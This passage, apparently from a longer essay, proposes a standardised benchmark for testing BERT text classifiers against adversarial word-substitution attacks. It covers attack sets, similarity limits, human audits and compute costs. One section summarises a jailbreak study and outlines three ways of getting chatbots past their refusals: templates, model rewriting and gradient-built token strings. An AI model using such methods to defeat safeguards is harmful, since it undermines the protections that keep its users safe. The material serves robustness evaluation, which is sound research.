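To keep their leaderboard reliable, Croce and colleagues also excluded three kinds of model: those whose gradients are zero, those that make random choices when classifying, and those that run an optimisation procedure on each input. These defences often make standard attacks fail without making the model much harder to fool, and no standard attack tests them reliably.

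Developers must supply the trained model, and the RobustBench team runs the attacks itself. The software raises a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, because an attack with less information should rarely succeed where they failed. The defence with the 52.4% claim triggered this warning. The team then ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. The leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found, so outside researchers can correct an entry with an adaptive attack.

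According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is still the most widely used standard of its kind. *VanillaBench* adds the accuracy of undefended models, which RobustBench lacks and readers need in order to see how much a defence lowers clean accuracy.

### Which steps work for text

Croce and colleagues expected their principles to apply to language too, and several do. A text benchmark can use a fixed set of attacks, score each model on the worst case, require access to the trained model, run the tests independently and publish the lowest robustness figure found.

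An image benchmark can fix the perturbation size and assume that nearly every permitted image keeps its label, so it needs no human judges and its accuracy figure has a clear meaning. No limit on word changes or similarity scores gives the same assurance for text. Any such limit admits some bad replacements and excludes some good ones, so a text benchmark has to choose a limit and then measure how many of the successful attacks are valid.

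The ban on random choices would also have a bigger drawback, because it would exclude SAFER and RanMASK, which were among the strongest defences in the TextDefender tests. AutoAttack offers a way to include them. For three randomised image classifiers, Croce and Hein averaged the gradient over 20 runs of the model at each step, and for each classifier they found a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. A text benchmark could similarly average the logits, as Li, Xu and colleagues did, and list these defences in a separate table because averaging still leaves some noise.

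AutoAttack's protection against misleading confidence scores is easier to adapt. One of its attacks maximises a ratio that a change of temperature cannot affect:

−(l_y − highest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Here l_y is the logit of the correct label. If the logits are 6, 4 and 1 and the first label is correct, the ratio is −2/5. Lowering the temperature to 0.05 multiplies all three logits by 20, which gives −40/100, the same value. The formula needs at least three labels, so it works for AG News but not for reviews labeled only positive or negative. A greedy attack on text only has to rank candidates, so an evaluator with access to the logits can use the simpler gap between the correct label's logit and the highest other logit. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change the order of these gaps, and the gap works for any number of labels.

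### What the standard has to fix

The differences between published BERT results point to twelve items:

- The threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises that the reason for a test should determine its method, and a spam filter facing outsiders needs a different test from a study of worst-case errors.
- The permitted changes, identical for all attacks so that the most lenient one doesn't decide the result.
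- The similarity check, including the encoder, the formula, the window and the text used for comparison. That text should be the original, because small changes can add up.
- The attacks, scored by the worst case for each text, which a weak attack can't inflate.
- A limit on queries or computation, since the strongest search method depends on it.
- The test texts, identified by row number. "AG News" doesn't say which items a study used or whether they included the headline.
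- The trained models and the number of random seeds, because two training runs can give similar clean accuracy and different robustness.
- Checks for confidence scores that mislead the attack.
- An adaptive attack on every defended model, since standard attacks may fail for reasons that an informed attacker could get around.
- A human audit for each dataset. Asthana and colleagues found that people kept the original label for about 81% of altered texts in three datasets of abusive comments, but only for 48% to 52% in three sentiment datasets.
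- The metrics and their denominators, with the underlying counts, so that readers can convert one metric into another.
- The code version and all the altered texts. Other researchers can then apply a stricter rule to the same texts without repeating the attack.

### A specification for BERT on AG News

The table lists a value for each of these for one test, an attack that replaces words in news items. Many of the values come from published studies, but no study has used this combination.

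| Item | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Any wrong topic counts as a success if readers still see the original topic; the evaluator has the model's weights and logits | Proposed; RobustBench also assumes full access |
| Words changed | At most 30%, each word only once, function words never | Published: Li, Xu and colleagues; TextFooler |
| Minimum similarity (word / sentence) | Loose: 0.7 / 0.85. Middle: 0.7 / 0.90. Strict: 0.8 / 0.90. All are cosines | Published: Hauser and colleagues |
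| Text compared | The whole altered item with the whole original | Comparison with the original published; whole-item window proposed |
| Attacks | TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack, beam search with eight texts, a label-only attack and random replacement | Methods published; selection proposed |
| Search limits | 50 candidates per word; 50 queries per word of text for each attack | Published: Li, Xu and colleagues |
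| Test texts | The 1,000 items that Jin and colleagues attacked, and 1,000 others kept secret | First set published; second proposed |
| Trained models | BERT-base uncased, two passes over the training data, ten seeds, all weights released | Model and passes published: Hauser and colleagues; the rest proposed |
| Confidence checks | Rank candidates by logit gap; repeat attacks that need confidence scores after recalibration | Recalibration published: Raina and colleagues; logit gap proposed |
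| Adaptive attack | None for ordinary BERT; at least one by outside researchers for a defended model | Proposed, after RobustBench |
| Human audit | 200 successful attacks at each level and 200 unaltered items; five people choose a topic for each | Proposed |
| Results | Clean accuracy, after-attack accuracy over all texts, success rate over correctly classified texts, queries and computation | Definitions published; combination proposed |
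| Release | Library version, full settings, row numbers and every altered text | Proposed; TCAB also releases its altered texts |

The similarity levels are the weakest part. Hauser and colleagues considered them fairly lenient, but nobody has shown that they suit a whole-item comparison. A pilot study with human judges should set the final values before anyone publishes a ranking, in line with TextAttack's advice to derive thresholds from human evaluation.

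The three levels are nested, so every altered text permitted at the strict level is also permitted at the looser ones. An evaluator can start with the strict level and then, at each looser level, attack only the texts that the model still classifies correctly. This saves queries and guarantees that accuracy never rises as the rules loosen. AutoAttack similarly saves time by running each attack only on the images that the previous ones failed to break.

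Random replacement belongs in the set because guided searches can miss easy successes. In the RobTest experiments, typos in randomly chosen places sometimes caused errors that typos in the most important words did not, as the next table shows. Random replacement also takes little compute.

Running ten seeds is feasible for ordinary fine-tuning of this model. Hauser and colleagues needed 19 minutes per model on AG News, so ten would take a little over three hours. Adversarial augmentation took them 45 hours, so ten runs would take almost 19 days, and a benchmark might have to accept three seeds for that defence.

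### Reporting a curve

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how accuracy depends on the chosen limit. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a comparison of defences for image classifiers, presents its results mainly as curves. Chen and colleagues also report accuracy at several strengths of change. The table shows some of their results for RoBERTa-base on SST-2 when RobTest adds typos. They generated at least 100 altered versions of each text at each strength. "Average" is the share of versions that the model classifies correctly, and "worst" is the share of texts for which it classifies every version correctly.

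| Strength of change | Random typos: average (%) | Random typos: worst (%) | Guided typos: average (%) | Guided typos: worst (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| 0.05 | 90.1 | 35.5 | 71.7 | 66.3 |
| 0.10 | 84.5 | 13.5 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| 0.20 | 73.5 | 2.1 | 54.6 | 29.7 |
| 0.30 | 65.5 | 0.4 | 53.9 | 18.8 |
| Final score | 82.7 | 21.4 | 63.8 | 49.8 |

Guided typos do more damage on average, but random typos break more texts. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the guided attack changes only the important words and so covers fewer possibilities. Worst-case figures also depend on how many versions of each text are tried. If each random version had an independent 1% chance of fooling the model, 100 versions would have a 63% chance of at least one success, while ten would have only a 10% chance. A benchmark that reports the worst case therefore has to state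 how many versions were tried.

The final scores combine the results from strong changes to weak ones with the formula

V_t = βV_(t−1) + (1 − β)θ_t

where θ_t is the accuracy at one strength and β is 0.5. The weakest change then provides half of the final score, the next a quarter, and so on. Chen and colleagues write that a smaller β gives heavily altered texts more weight, but in this formula it gives them less. One model has four final scores between 21 and 83, and another choice of β would produce four more. The curves avoid that choice.

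Published results for BERT on AG News give a rough first version of the curve. The accuracies below come from Hauser and colleagues, who attacked their model with TextFooler on 1,000 texts. The last three columns show 95% margins of error in percentage points. The final two assume, like the earlier made-up example, that accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds.

| Level | Accuracy (%) | Margin from texts alone | Margin with one model | Margin with ten models |
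|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 73.3 | ±2.7 | ±10.2 | ±4.1 |
| Middle | 83.6 | ±2.3 | ±10.1 | ±3.9 |
| Strict | 87.5 | ±2.0 | ±10.0 | ±3.7 |

The full test would probably give lower accuracies, because five more attacks could break texts that TextFooler missed. Beside each point, the report should give the share of successful attacks for which people still chose the original topic. With 200 audited texts, that share has a margin of at most ±7 percentage points. If people did not choose the original topic for most of the successful attacks at a given level, readers can learn little about the model from its accuracy there, however precise.

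The horizontal axis could also show the strength of the change instead of similarity. In human tests by Chen and colleagues, strength predicted validity better than USE similarity, grammar errors or a language model's measure of fluency, although Dyrmishi and colleagues found no such link for labels. If evaluators release every altered text, others can count the changed words and redraw the curve with either axis. However, a new attack run under a tighter limit might succeed with changes that the first attack never tried.

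### Counting the cost of an attack

The limit of 50 queries per word counts all queries equally, even though some require much more computation than others. In the TextDefender tests on AG News, TextFooler made an average of 317 queries per text against BERT and 350 against SAFER. But SAFER ran BERT on 100 random copies of the text for every query, so those 350 queries required about 35,000 runs of the model.

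Researchers who study jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests it should refuse, have the same problem on a larger scale. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure an attack's cost in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. They estimate one run of a model as

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

For BERT-base and a 60-token news item, that comes to about 13 billion operations. TextFooler's queries would then take roughly 4 trillion operations per text against BERT and 460 trillion against SAFER. These totals exclude the models that an attack itself runs. TextFooler runs the Universal Sentence Encoder on its candidates, and BAE runs BERT to propose words for each position.

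Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten language models with three attacks, using ten random seeds for each combination. The first attack inserts the request into ready-made templates, the second has another language model rewrite it, and the third uses gradients to build a string of misleading tokens. Each attack had ten steps, but one step of the gradient attack evaluates 128 candidate prompts. Against the smallest Qwen2.5 model, all three reached a 99% success rate, but the average computation needed to reach 50% success was 8.2 trillion operations for the templates, 15.5 trillion for rewriting and 20.0 trillion for the gradient attack.

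As with BERT, the choice of attack could reverse a comparison of models. Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B lowered the rewriting attack's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised the gradient attack's success rate from 36% to 67%.

Computation is an imperfect measure of robustness because a larger model takes more computation to run even if it is no harder to fool. The rewriting attack succeeded about equally often on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and on one with 14 times as many parameters. It needed 2.5 times as much computation to reach 50% success on the larger model, and at least some of that increase reflects the model's size. A comparison of BERT-base with BERT-large would have the same bias. A benchmark should therefore report both queries and operations, because queries matter most to someone attacking an online service, which pays for the computation, while operations matter most to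 someone attacking a private copy of the model.

### Objections

One standard cannot represent every attacker. The specification above forbids misspellings, for instance, which are among the easiest ways to get an insult past a filter. A benchmark can add separate tests for misspellings, inserted text and paraphrases, much as RobustBench has separate leaderboards for different kinds of image change. Developers could then advertise only their best result, so the rules should require them to report results for every test. Even then, the results would only support comparisons between models. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score on RobustBench does not guarantee safety in use, and this warning would apply even more to text, where attackers have more options.

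Developers may also learn to defeat only the fixed attacks. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the ultimate attack. Keeping the test texts secret doesn't solve this, because developers can tune a defence to an attack's method without seeing the texts. Adaptive attacks by outsiders help more, and the organisers can also change the benchmark's own attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that assembles a new set of attacks from AutoAttack's components. The same approach would suit TextAttack, which has separate searches, constraints and sources of candidates. Each new set makes old scores obsolete, but the organisers can retest the old models if they have kept the weights.

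Experience with image models suggests that a shared standard would make mistaken claims of robustness easier to find but couldn't prevent them. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a cycle in which such claims still collapse under stronger attacks or wider threat models, and recommends reporting the worst case over several kinds of change to the input.

The test may also reward models for ignoring words. A classifier that barely reacts to any single word would keep the same answer after many word replacements, including some that should change it. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) used contrast sets, which contain slightly altered examples with different correct labels, and found major weaknesses in fine-tuned models. Adding a contrast set would expose this false robustness, though someone would first have to write one for AG News.

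The last objection is cost. The proposed audit needs 3,000 judgments for the altered texts and 1,000 for the unaltered ones for each model. Asthana and colleagues collected about 28,000 for TCAB, so auditing one model is manageable, but a leaderboard of 100 defended models would need 400,000. The organisers could audit only the highest-ranked models and those with surprising results.

A more thorough audit would also check several successful versions of each text, because an attack that stops at the first change that flips the model's prediction may return a bad replacement when a good one exists. Fazla and colleagues' attack already collects several successes before choosing one. Judging three altered versions of each text would raise the total for one model to 10,000 judgments.

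The automatic part also takes a lot of computation. If each of the six attacks averaged 350 queries per text, testing ten models on 1,000 texts at three levels would take 63 million queries, or fewer if texts already broken by an earlier attack were skipped. A small laboratory could run fewer seeds, skip the audit and publish the wider margins that result. The leaderboard could mark such a result as unaudited, as RobustBench marks entries without a trained model as unverified.
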